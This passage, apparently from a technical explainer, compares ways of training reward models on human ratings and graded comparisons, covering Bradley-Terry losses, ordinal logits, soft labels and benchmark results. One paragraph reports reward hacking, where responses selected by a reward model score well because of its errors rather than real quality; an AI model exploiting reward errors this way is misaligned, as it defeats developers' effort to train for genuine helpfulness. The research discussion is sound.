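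Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.489 for the raw verdicts. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers removed outlying verdicts and widely split pairs, and to 0.878 after they dropped near-ties. As with HelpSteer2's ratings, the filtering itself accounts for much of the increase. Dropping near-ties also raises kappa because it removes pairs near the middle of the scale, which increases the variance of the verdicts.

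The raw figure is lower than the 0.71 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings before final filtering. If both figures come from the same stage of the project, the graded comparisons were less reliable than the ratings, although there are theoretical reasons to expect the opposite.

The averaged verdicts correlate at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness grades. This is unsurprising, since the same people made both judgements in one sitting and may have kept their verdicts in line with the grades they had just given. The dataset is therefore better for comparing training methods than for predicting the results of two independent annotation projects.

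### Plain, margin and scaled Bradley-Terry losses

The researchers tested three ways to train on the comparisons. Let Δ = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, and let m be the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The losses are

plain: −log σ(Δ)

margin: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(Δ)

The plain loss ignores the strength of the preference. The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, pushes the reward gap to exceed m. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the training data. The table gives each loss for several reward gaps.

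| Reward gap Δ | Annotators' verdict | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Much better | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss can be high even when the reward model puts the responses in the right order, as in the fourth row. The scaled loss is lower there but higher for a serious mistake, as in the last row. The researchers suggest that the scaled loss may also be more robust to annotation errors, because it gives the least weight to pairs with only a slight difference, where annotators are more likely to pick the wrong winner.

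The scaled loss can also change which response the model favours. Suppose that, across a group of similar pairs, annotators judge the longer response much better half the time and the shorter one slightly better the other half. The plain loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. The scaled loss gives the judgements for the longer response three times the weight, so it is lowest when that response's reward is higher by log 3, or 1.10.

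Both the margin and the scaled loss treat the codes 1, 2 and 3 as evenly spaced numbers, as squared error does with grades. An ordinal likelihood for graded comparisons could learn the spacing instead.

### Results for 70-billion-parameter models

All the reward models in the next table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. RewardBench has 2,985 test questions in four categories, and the overall score is the average of the four accuracies. The Chat-Hard category contains pairs of one good response and one great one.

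| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
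| Regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with weight extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels, including the strength of preference. The scaled loss results support this view, but the margin loss also uses preference strength and did no better than the plain loss.

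Every Bradley-Terry version scored at least a point higher when its training started from the helpfulness regression model. Only the scaled version scored higher than the regression model itself, which scored 93.0.

The new judgements seem to account for this improvement, because a second stage of training on pairs made from the HelpSteer2 ratings did not produce it and scored 92.9. Training on comparisons first and ratings second scored 92.2. The researchers suspect that this order fails because a Bradley-Terry model's outputs are far outside the 0-to-4 range, so regression begins with very large errors.

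The weight extrapolation in the last row moves the network's weights further in the direction they changed during the second stage. It needs no extra training data.

The researchers also trained models to read both responses together and name the better one, with or without a written justification. None scored above 90.0.

### How much do the small differences mean?

With 2,985 questions and an accuracy of about 93%, chance could easily move a score by half a point, so the 0.3-point gap between the two approaches is no evidence for either. The plain Bradley-Terry model scored 1.5 points lower than the helpfulness regression model, which is a larger gap, but it comes from a single comparison of two training recipes.

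The researchers also used RewardBench to make some choices. For each training run, they evaluated up to four checkpoints and reported the highest score. For the five-attribute model, they searched about four million combinations of weights for the best one. This model still scored lower than the one that predicts only helpfulness, so the extra attributes evidently did not help on this benchmark. They tried 28 factors for weight extrapolation, so part of the 0.4 gain may be luck.

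After submitting the paper, the researchers learned that 42 of their prompts shared a sequence of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. Retraining the combined model without these prompts lowered its score from 93.7 to 93.3. They consider this change minimal, but if the regression-only model still scored 93.0 without the prompts, the combined model's lead would shrink from 0.7 points to 0.3. They do not report the regression-only model's score after removing the prompts.

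The data were not fully matched either. Dropping near-ties and widely split verdicts removed a third of the pairs from the comparison data, but the regression models could still learn from both responses in those pairs. This may help explain the plain Bradley-Terry model's low score on Chat-Hard, where the responses are closest in quality.

The filtering choices mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Keeping the pairs with widely split verdicts lowered the combined model's score to 92.7. Keeping those pairs and also using all the verdicts, instead of only the three closest, lowered it to 92.3.

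The regression models also trained for longer, with two passes through the ratings (roughly 320 steps) compared with one pass (about 53 steps) for the Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models were given only one pass because a second made them overfit.

RewardBench is a limited test. GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for some of the Chat-Hard questions. The best model trailed a rival whose training data included GPT-4 judgements by 11 to 19 points on those questions, but was within about 2 points of it on questions with human answers. Scores above 90 also leave little room to tell good reward models apart, and a successor has since replaced RewardBench.

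An ordinal model trained on the same ratings would probably have scored close to the regression models on RewardBench, because the benchmark tests only how models rank responses to the same prompt.

### Effects on the trained language models

A reward model is useful only if it improves the language model trained with it. The appendix of *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports two experiments that train language models. One uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses in both benchmarks below, and higher scores are better.

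| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on direct comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO on converted ratings | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| PPO with the best combined reward model | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| PPO with an older regression reward model | 38.2 | 49.3 |

DPO worked much better with direct comparisons than with comparisons converted from ratings, which made the language model worse than before training. This is further evidence against converting ratings into comparisons. However, DPO cannot use ratings in their original form, so the result does not show that ratings are less useful to a regression or ordinal model.

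The PPO results are not a matched test. The older regression model started from Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, and had scored only 88.8 on RewardBench. A second round of PPO also improved the language model trained with the combined reward but not the other language model. A fairer test would compare the regression model that scored 93.0 with the scaled Bradley-Terry model that scored 92.7.

The choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm had a larger effect. With the same combined reward model, REINFORCE reached 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 85.0 on Arena Hard.

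### A second matched test with smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues repeated the comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), using 40 language models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each model once with squared error on HelpSteer2's ratings and once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons. Regression did better on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models, with an average score of 75.6 against 62.6. The table shows four examples.

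| Base model | Regression | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 |

Many of the Bradley-Terry runs seem to have failed. Falcon3 10B, the largest model in the study, got 95.5% of the Chat questions right with regression but only 53% with the Bradley-Terry loss, where random guessing would get 50%. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training.

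They suggest that the gap shrinks as the base model gets stronger, which would fit the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their own scores don't show this clearly. The gap is 16 points for Gemma 2 9B, which had the highest regression score. The smallest gaps are mostly among the weakest models, where neither method worked well.

Regression had a small advantage because the researchers chose the attribute weights that best predicted the comparisons in the validation set. But choosing a handful of weights this way is unlikely to explain an average gap of 13 points. The researchers also trained the Bradley-Terry models without the scaled loss and did not start them from regression models, the two changes that had helped most at 70 billion parameters.

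A developer with a small model and only about 7,000 pairs would therefore be safer with regression than with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The results do not show that comparisons contain less information than ratings, because a failed training run leaves most of the information unused.

### Score ranges and absolute cutoffs

A regression model's scores are also easier to interpret. They usually stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. The best combined model started from a regression model, but its rewards for the RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. The Bradley-Terry loss did not keep the rewards on the original scale, and the weight extrapolation may have stretched them further.

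Suppose a developer wants to build a training set from responses that are at least mostly helpful. With a regression model, they can keep responses with a predicted grade of 3 or more. An ordinal model would allow a more explicit rule, such as requiring an 80% chance of a grade of 3 or more. A Bradley-Terry cutoff of 0 or −15 doesn't correspond to any grade, and after retraining it could keep a very different share of responses.

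Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering data. They say developers can use Bradley-Terry models only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to one prompt. This restriction is slightly too strict, because *Poolwise* found that models trained on comparisons still provide useful information about the level of quality across prompts.

A developer could have annotators grade a few hundred responses, see which Bradley-Terry rewards correspond to which grades, and use that to choose a cutoff. The developer would have to repeat this calibration for each new version of the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists calibration among the checks for reward models trained on comparisons, along with accuracy on held-out pairs and the behaviour of language models trained with them.

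### Training on both at once

A developer can also use both losses throughout training, so that the model keeps an output on the rating scale. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give one network two output layers. One outputs a reward r and learns from comparisons, and the other predicts a grade for each attribute and learns from ratings. The total loss adds the average Bradley-Terry loss over the comparisons to the average squared error over the rated responses. The two datasets can contain different prompts and responses. After training, a single pass through the network produces both the reward, which the developer can use to rank responses, and the predicted grades, which the developer can use to apply a cutoff.

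The researchers connect the two losses with a bound. Suppose each response has a true score, and let e and e′ be the errors in the predicted scores of two responses. The logistic function is never steeper than 1/4, so the error in the predicted preference probability is at most |e − e′| / 4. They conclude that

average error in preference probability ≤ ¼ · √(2 · MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. With an MSE of 0.25, the predicted probabilities would be wrong by at most 0.18 on average. This constant is valid if the errors on the two responses are unrelated and average out to zero. If the errors always have the same size and opposite signs, the limit rises to 0.25.

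The bound works in only one direction, because preference probabilities can be accurate even if the overall level of the rewards is wrong. It also requires the scores to be in log-odds, the unit of Bradley-Terry rewards. Helpfulness grades are on a different scale, so predicting them accurately does not by itself guarantee accurate preference probabilities.

A further theorem states that, with enough data, joint training gives both outputs a lower mean squared error than separate training. Intuitively, the shared part of the network learns from more labels. But this assumes that the same features of a response explain both its ratings and its comparisons. If annotators attend to different qualities in the two tasks, as Bansal and colleagues suspected, training on one set of labels could make the network worse at predicting the other.

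The researchers also prove that a high reward guarantees a minimum average for the predicted grades:

average predicted grade ≥ c · r − ε

They use this to explain why the reward alone worked about as well as the reward combined with the grades. But a higher reward raises only the guaranteed minimum, so the actual average can still fall, and the guarantee is weak if ε is large.

### Gains from joint training

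Zhang and colleagues trained models on 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset and on HelpSteer2's ratings. The RewardBench scores below compare joint training with training on one dataset alone.

| Base model and output | One dataset | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, reward | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2B, average predicted grade | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, average predicted grade | 66.0 | 79.9 |

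These gains are large, but the jointly trained models also had more data. Adding 40,000 comparisons to 20,000 ratings might help simply because the comparisons cover more prompts.

The regression baselines also seem weak. Ahrabian and colleagues trained the same two base models on HelpSteer2's ratings and got scores of 64.6 and 77.6, close to those of the jointly trained models. This is probably because they tuned the attribute weights, whereas a plain average gives verbosity as much weight as correctness. Zhang and colleagues report 89.0 for a jointly trained Mistral model with a gating layer like ArmoRM's, compared with 79.9 for the plain average. How the developer combines the attributes can therefore matter as much as joint training.

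An experiment on distribution shift has better controls. The comparisons came from a different dataset, Skywork80K, and the researchers kept only the HelpSteer2 ratings whose responses also appear in it. Joint training therefore added new labels but no new responses. The researchers used the reward models for PPO and for picking the best of up to 405 responses, with prompts from Unified-Feedback. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, provided the "gold" scores in place of human judgement.

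With Gemma 2B, joint training gave the highest gold scores in both tests. Combining the outputs of two separately trained models did well under PPO, but did worse than the plain Bradley-Terry model at picking the best of many responses. The researchers attribute the worse result to the weak regression model.

A Bradley-Terry model with added regularisation picked responses with lower gold scores as the number of candidates grew, a sign of reward hacking, in which responses score well because of the reward model's errors. With Mistral 7B, the models trained only on comparisons showed no clear reward hacking under the shift, though joint training still did better.

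These results suggest that grades can make a comparison-trained reward model more robust, even when they add no new responses. But the gold model was itself trained on preference data, so the experiment does not show whether people would have graded the selected responses higher.

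## Can ordinal likelihoods be used when annotators compare responses?

Yes, an ordered logit can model graded comparisons because the verdicts form an ordered scale, from "the first response is much better" to "the second is much better". The score is the difference between the two responses' rewards, and training estimates how large this difference has to be for each verdict. The margin and scaled Bradley-Terry losses also use the strength of a preference, but they require the developer to fix the spacing of the verdicts in advance.

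### An ordered logit on the reward gap

*Beyond Binary Preferences* works this out for verdicts from −3 to +3. Call the first response A and the second B, and let s be the reward gap r(x, B) − r(x, A), so that positive verdicts and positive gaps both favour B. Seven verdicts need six thresholds. It is convenient to number them by the stronger of the two verdicts they separate, so ζ_1 lies between 0 and 1, ζ_3 between 2 and 3, and ζ_−1 between −1 and 0. There is no ζ_0. For k = 1, 2 or 3, the ordered logit gives

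P(verdict of k or higher) = σ(s − ζ_k)

P(verdict of −k or lower) = σ(ζ_−k − s)

The table shows the probabilities for thresholds of −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Verdict | s = −1 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (A much better) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| −2 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
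| 3 (B much better) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed verdict. Its slope has the same form as for ratings, so a weak preference can push the rewards closer together. If the gap is 3 and the annotator says B is only slightly better (a verdict of 1), the slope is 0.82 − 0.08 = 0.74, and training shrinks the gap until it reaches 1, halfway between ζ_1 and ζ_2. The plain, margin and scaled versions of the Bradley-Terry loss would all keep widening the gap. Under the ordered logit, only the two extreme verdicts push the rewards apart without limit.

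Simpler models are special cases. If annotators can only choose A or B, a single threshold at 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model. If they can also declare a tie, two thresholds at −ζ_1 and ζ_1 give a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. In their notation, the probability of preferring B is

e^(r(x, B)) / (e^(r(x, B)) + λ·e^(r(x, A))) = σ(s − log λ)

so ζ_1 is log λ. A λ of 1.65 puts the thresholds at about −0.5 and 0.5.

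Unlike the thresholds for ratings, the thresholds for comparisons have a definite location, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the gap between two responses' rewards. As with other comparisons, the data don't determine the overall level of the rewards.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* points out that the same likelihood could train a language model directly through DPO. DPO would replace the reward r(x, y) with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and original language models give the response and β is a constant. The researchers leave testing this to future work.

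### Why swapping the responses makes the thresholds symmetric

Suppose an annotator sees the same two responses in the opposite order. The gap changes from s to −s. If the order does not influence the annotator, a verdict of k becomes −k, so a verdict of k or higher at gap s must be exactly as likely as a verdict of −k or lower at gap −s:

σ(s − ζ_k) = σ(ζ_−k + s)

Because σ is strictly increasing, the two arguments must be equal, so ζ_−k = −ζ_k. Theorem 3.2 of *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves this separately for each verdict. The same reasoning applies to ordered probit, but not to asymmetric noise such as the complementary log-log.

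A symmetric model therefore learns only three thresholds and mirrors them. The asymmetric version learns all six, which would help if annotators tended to favour whichever response they read first. B would then have to be slightly better than A to seem equal, which would shift all six thresholds upwards together.

The researchers also suggest loss aversion and negativity bias as possible causes of asymmetry, because annotators may praise more cautiously than they criticise. But a verdict of −3 praises A and criticises B, while a verdict of 3 does the reverse, so such a bias should affect both ends of the scale equally. Only an effect of the order of the responses can make the two ends differ.

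### Soft labels

Another way to use the strength of a preference is to turn each verdict into a probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* traces this method to a 2024 report on Apple's language models. If p is the probability assigned to a verdict and s is now the preferred response's reward minus the other's, the loss is

−p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log σ(−s)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for a group of annotators in which a share p chose the preferred response. The loss is lowest when σ(s) = p, so each verdict has its own best reward gap, log[p / (1 − p)]. The table shows these gaps for an example with four verdicts.

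| Verdict | p | Best reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |

Soft labels and the ordered logit both stop weak preferences from pushing rewards far apart. But with soft labels, the developer chooses the gaps between rewards, and training doesn't correct them if annotators use "slightly better" differently than the developer assumed.

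### Grades as estimates of a preference probability

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* offers a justification for soft labels. Let q be the share of the population that would prefer B to A. Annotators don't know q, but the paper assumes that their numerical labels equal q on average. It calls this assumption the "wisdom of the crowd" and cites Francis Galton's 1907 article about a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Many guesses were far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

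Binary labels satisfy this assumption if annotators are random members of the population. When q is 0.8, 80% of them give a label of 1 and 20% a label of 0, so the mean is 0.8. Finer labels can have the same mean with less noise. The table uses only the labels on either side of 0.8.

| Available labels | How annotators use them when q = 0.8 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 20% give 0, 80% give 1 | 0.16 |
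| 0, 0.5, 1 | 40% give 0.5, 60% give 1 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 80% give 0.75, 20% give 1 | 0.01 |

The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so its expected value depends only on the label's mean. With unlimited data, all three sets of labels would therefore lead to the same reward model. With limited data, the finer labels can help because they are less noisy. The paper's main theorem shows this using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. The complexity with finer labels is never higher than with coarser ones, so the guarantee of performance on new data is at least as good. The theorem doesn't give the size of any improvement.

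The weak point is the assumption that the labels are unbiased. The researchers recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. That definition is about how many people would agree, but annotators usually grade how large the difference is. In HelpSteer2-Preference's guidelines, for example, "slightly better" covers minor differences in clarity or formatting. Nearly everyone may agree on which response in such a pair is better, so a label of 0.75 could be far too low.

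An ordered logit can adapt to such guidelines. If annotators reliably recognise slight improvements, training can, for example, move ζ_1 to 2 and ζ_2 to 8. A pair with a gap of 5 would then get a verdict of 1 about 90% of the time, and annotators would prefer the lower-scoring response less than 0.1% of the time.

The researchers reject models with thresholds because a tie model already has one extra parameter to tune, and a model for five verdicts would need more. This objection is weak if the thresholds are learned during training, and a symmetric model for five verdicts has only two.

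To test finer labels, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B on simulated judgements. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true preference probabilities for about 80,000 pairs, and the researchers drew random labels whose mean matched the probability for each pair. They repeated each run five times. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
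|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the middle level. Accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset hardly changed, with all averages between 93.3% and 94.0%. These labels are unbiased by construction, so the results show how much finer labels help if the assumption is true, but do not test whether human verdicts satisfy it.

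A second experiment varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. With up to 75% ties, RewardBench accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the result without ties, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Accuracy on pairs from the original dataset improved slightly. When all the pairs were ties, the model learned nothing useful, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly. Developers who discard ties may therefore be losing usable data. The paper reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference but merged the top two and discarded the rest.

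### Benchmark results for the ordered logit

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests its losses on human judgements, using the graded comparisons in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset, starting from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle differences and whether it is biased by style.

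The table shows each loss's average published score across 12 configurations (three models, two datasets and two benchmarks) and how often it had the highest score.

| Loss | RM-Bench | RewardBench | Overall | Times best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 63.8 | 78.5 | 71.1 | 7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 62.0 | 76.8 | 69.4 | 2 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 62.8 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 60.7 | 75.3 | 68.0 | 1 |
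| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 60.1 | 75.1 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 59.9 | 73.8 | 66.8 | 1 |

The symmetric ordered logit beat the best of the three existing methods (scaled, margin and soft labels) in seven of 12 configurations, by 0.2 to 4.1 points (median 1.0). In the other five, it trailed by 0.6 to 3.9 points. Its average lead over the best existing method across all 12 is only 0.2 points, but this comparison favours the existing methods, because a developer cannot know in advance which of the three will do best. Its average lead over scaled Bradley-Terry alone is 1.8 points.

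The researchers used a single random seed, so chance could account for many of these differences. The two ordered logit models give an idea of how much results can vary. They differ by only three parameters, which should be easy to estimate from thousands of comparisons, so the models should be nearly identical if the thresholds really are symmetric. Yet the symmetric model's scores range from 0.9 points lower to 7.9 points higher than the asymmetric model's. The researchers read its better average as evidence that human preferences are symmetric, but unstable training is at least as likely an explanation. Checking whether the asymmetric model's six thresholds are symmetric would test this more directly.

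The tuning may also have favoured the ordinal methods. The reported search covers the strength of the threshold penalty, with values that vary by model and dataset, but not the margins, scaling weights or soft-label probabilities.

The symmetric model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2. Ahrabian and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer2, and got 83.2 with regression on the ratings and 68.7 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The two studies used different starting checkpoints and training settings, but the similar scores suggest that an ordinal likelihood can make comparisons about as useful as ratings for a model of this size. The main benchmark tables in *Beyond Binary Preferences* do not include the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

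### Label noise

The researchers also corrupted some of HelpSteer2's verdicts before training the symmetric model. In one test they moved verdicts up or down by one level, with equal probability, and in the other they replaced verdicts with random ones. The table shows the RewardBench scores for Llama.

| Share of verdicts corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
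| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

The researchers call the first kind of noise systematic and say the learned thresholds absorb it. But this noise moves verdicts up or down at random, so it is not systematic and shifting the thresholds cannot correct it. The noise is also mild because it never reverses a preference. A verdict of 1 becomes 0 or 2, but never −1. The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of a preference, so it might work just as well, but the researchers did not test it or any other alternative on the corrupted data.

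Random replacement is a harder test, because three of the seven possible replacements reverse a given preference. The model lost about 4 points when a quarter of the verdicts were random and about 9 when half were. Again, there are no results for another loss function to compare with.

In the first column, the score rises from 80.8 to 84.6 between the last two rows, even though corrupting more verdicts should not improve a reward model. Chance can evidently produce differences of nearly 4 points between single runs, which is more than most of the gaps between the losses on the benchmarks.

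### Smaller error margins

When a reward model ranks two responses wrongly, the error margin is the amount by which the worse response's reward exceeds the better one's. On RewardBench, the mean error margin was 3.83 for a plain Bradley-Terry model and 0.50 for the symmetric ordered logit. The largest margins were about 20 and 2.5, respectively. The researchers conclude that the ordinal model makes less severe errors and is better calibrated.

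However, the two models measure reward in different units. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps widening the reward gap for every pair the model ranks correctly, while the ordered logit and the penalty on its thresholds keep gaps small. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry rewards by 7.6 would leave every ranking unchanged but lower the mean error margin to 0.50 and the largest to about 2.6. The difference in units could therefore explain the whole reduction.

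The Bradley-Terry model is overconfident if one takes its rewards literally. A reward gap of 20 means odds of nearly 500 million to one, but the model was wrong. A developer can, however, correct general overconfidence by rescaling the rewards. To compare the models' calibration, the researchers would have to check how often each model is right at each level of predicted confidence.

The ordinal model also made fewer errors (282 compared with 433), and this difference does not depend on the unit. But 282 errors on RewardBench's 2,985 questions would mean an accuracy of 90.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the scores reported for the same method elsewhere in the paper (94.1, 72.8, 89.7 and 80.4 in the four categories). The error analysis may have used a different checkpoint or only some of the questions.

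### Thresholds fitted after training

It would be convenient to freeze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fit only the thresholds. The researchers tried this with three models trained on HelpSteer2 and compared their predicted verdicts with those of a symmetric ordered logit whose thresholds were trained together with the network.

| Model | Exact verdict, training data | Exact verdict, test data | Within one level, test data | Mean absolute error, test data |
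|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, joint training | 60.2% | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 29.2% | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels | 14.7% | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 27.2% | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |

The paper concludes that fitting thresholds afterwards cannot recover what joint training learns. But the baselines are so poor that something probably went wrong with the fit. On the test data, two of the three predict the exact verdict less often than random guessing among the seven verdicts, which would be right 14% of the time.

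Always predicting 0 would probably do better still. The test set has 448 pairs, while HelpSteer2-Preference has 352 validation pairs after its creators dropped those with an average verdict of 0. The other 96 pairs, or 21%, are therefore probably 0s. If so, always predicting 0 would be right for those pairs, and its mean absolute error would be at most 2.36 even if every other verdict were −3 or 3. The scaled model's error is 2.67.

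Poor generalisation cannot be the only cause, because the soft-label model predicts the exact verdict for 14.7% of its own training pairs, while always predicting 0 would probably be right for about 22% of them. One likely cause is that the researchers fitted the thresholds without a scale factor for the rewards. They also fitted them to the reward models' training pairs, where the reward gaps are probably larger than on new pairs. The fit may also not have run for long enough. A fairer test would fit the thresholds and a scale factor to pairs that were not used to train the reward model.

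The joint model's reported accuracy also depends on the dataset. According to the paper's introduction, the method predicts verdicts to within one level about 85% of the time on held-out data. That figure comes from HelpSteer3's validation data, where exact accuracy is about 55%. On HelpSteer2's test set, the method predicts 72.5% of verdicts to within one level and 29.7% exactly. HelpSteer3 has several times as many comparisons, which may explain some of the difference, but its verdicts could also be easier to predict.

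### Learning a distribution over ratings from comparisons

The models above need annotators to say how much better a response is. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* needs only the winner of each pair, but its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM) outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9.

The model has no separate output layer for the reward. A prompt asks the language model to rate a response from 1 to 9, and the researchers read off the probabilities that it gives to the nine digits as its next token. They rescale these to add up to 1. To train on a comparison, they treat the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses, s_c and s_r, as independent random draws and maximise the probability that the chosen response gets the higher one:

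P(s_c > s_r) = Σ_k P(s_c = k) · P(s_r < k)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose there are only three ratings and the model gives these probabilities.

| Rating | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The chosen response wins with a 2 if the other gets a 1, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. It wins with a 3 if the other gets a 1 or a 2, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The total is 0.55, so the loss is 0.60. The rejected response gets the higher rating with probability 0.16, and the two tie with probability 0.29.

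The ties increase the loss because the formula requires s_c to be strictly higher. If the annotator has to pick a winner, the probabilities of the two choices should add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.71. Splitting the probability of a tie evenly between the two choices would fix this and lower the loss to 0.36. Ties are less common with nine ratings, but the loss still rewards the model for avoiding them.

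Training shifts the chosen response's probability towards higher ratings and the rejected response's towards lower ones. In the example, moving 0.1 of the chosen response's probability from 2 to 3 adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to P(s_c > s_r), because a 3 also beats a rejected response rated 2, which has probability 0.3. Over many comparisons, this pushes responses that usually win towards 9 and responses that usually lose towards 1, even if all of them are good.

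### How the model differs from a cumulative-link model

OPRM has no latent score or thresholds, so it avoids the proportional-odds assumption and can assign any probabilities to the nine ratings. For a joke that people either love or hate, it could assign a probability of one half to 1 and one half to 9. The researchers suggest that a wide distribution means that the model is uncertain or that annotators disagree.

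Comparisons give little support for reading the probabilities that way, because very different distributions can fit them equally well. If one response always gets a 9 and the other an 8, P(s_c > s_r) is 1, and it is also 1 for ratings of 2 and 1. The loss therefore doesn't determine the overall rating level for each prompt, and neither does the Bradley-Terry loss. The spread isn't determined either. If annotators split evenly between two responses, the loss is as low as possible when one response always gets a 5 and the other gets a 4 half the time and a 6 half the time, although nothing in the data suggests that the second response is more controversial.

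In an ordered logit trained on ratings, a probability of 0.3 for grade 3 predicts that about 30% of annotators would give that grade. OPRM's probabilities have no such link to observed ratings. Its information about absolute quality has to come from the language model's earlier training, patterns shared across prompts, and the instruction that 1–3 means bad, 4–6 normal and 7–9 good.

Because a response has no single score, the training loss and the final reward can also favour different responses. The researchers use the mean rating as the reward. Suppose response A always gets a 5, while B gets a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. B beats A 60% of the time, but its mean rating is 4. This cannot happen in a cumulative-link model with shared thresholds, because the response with the higher score is more likely to exceed any given grade.

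### Results and quality labels

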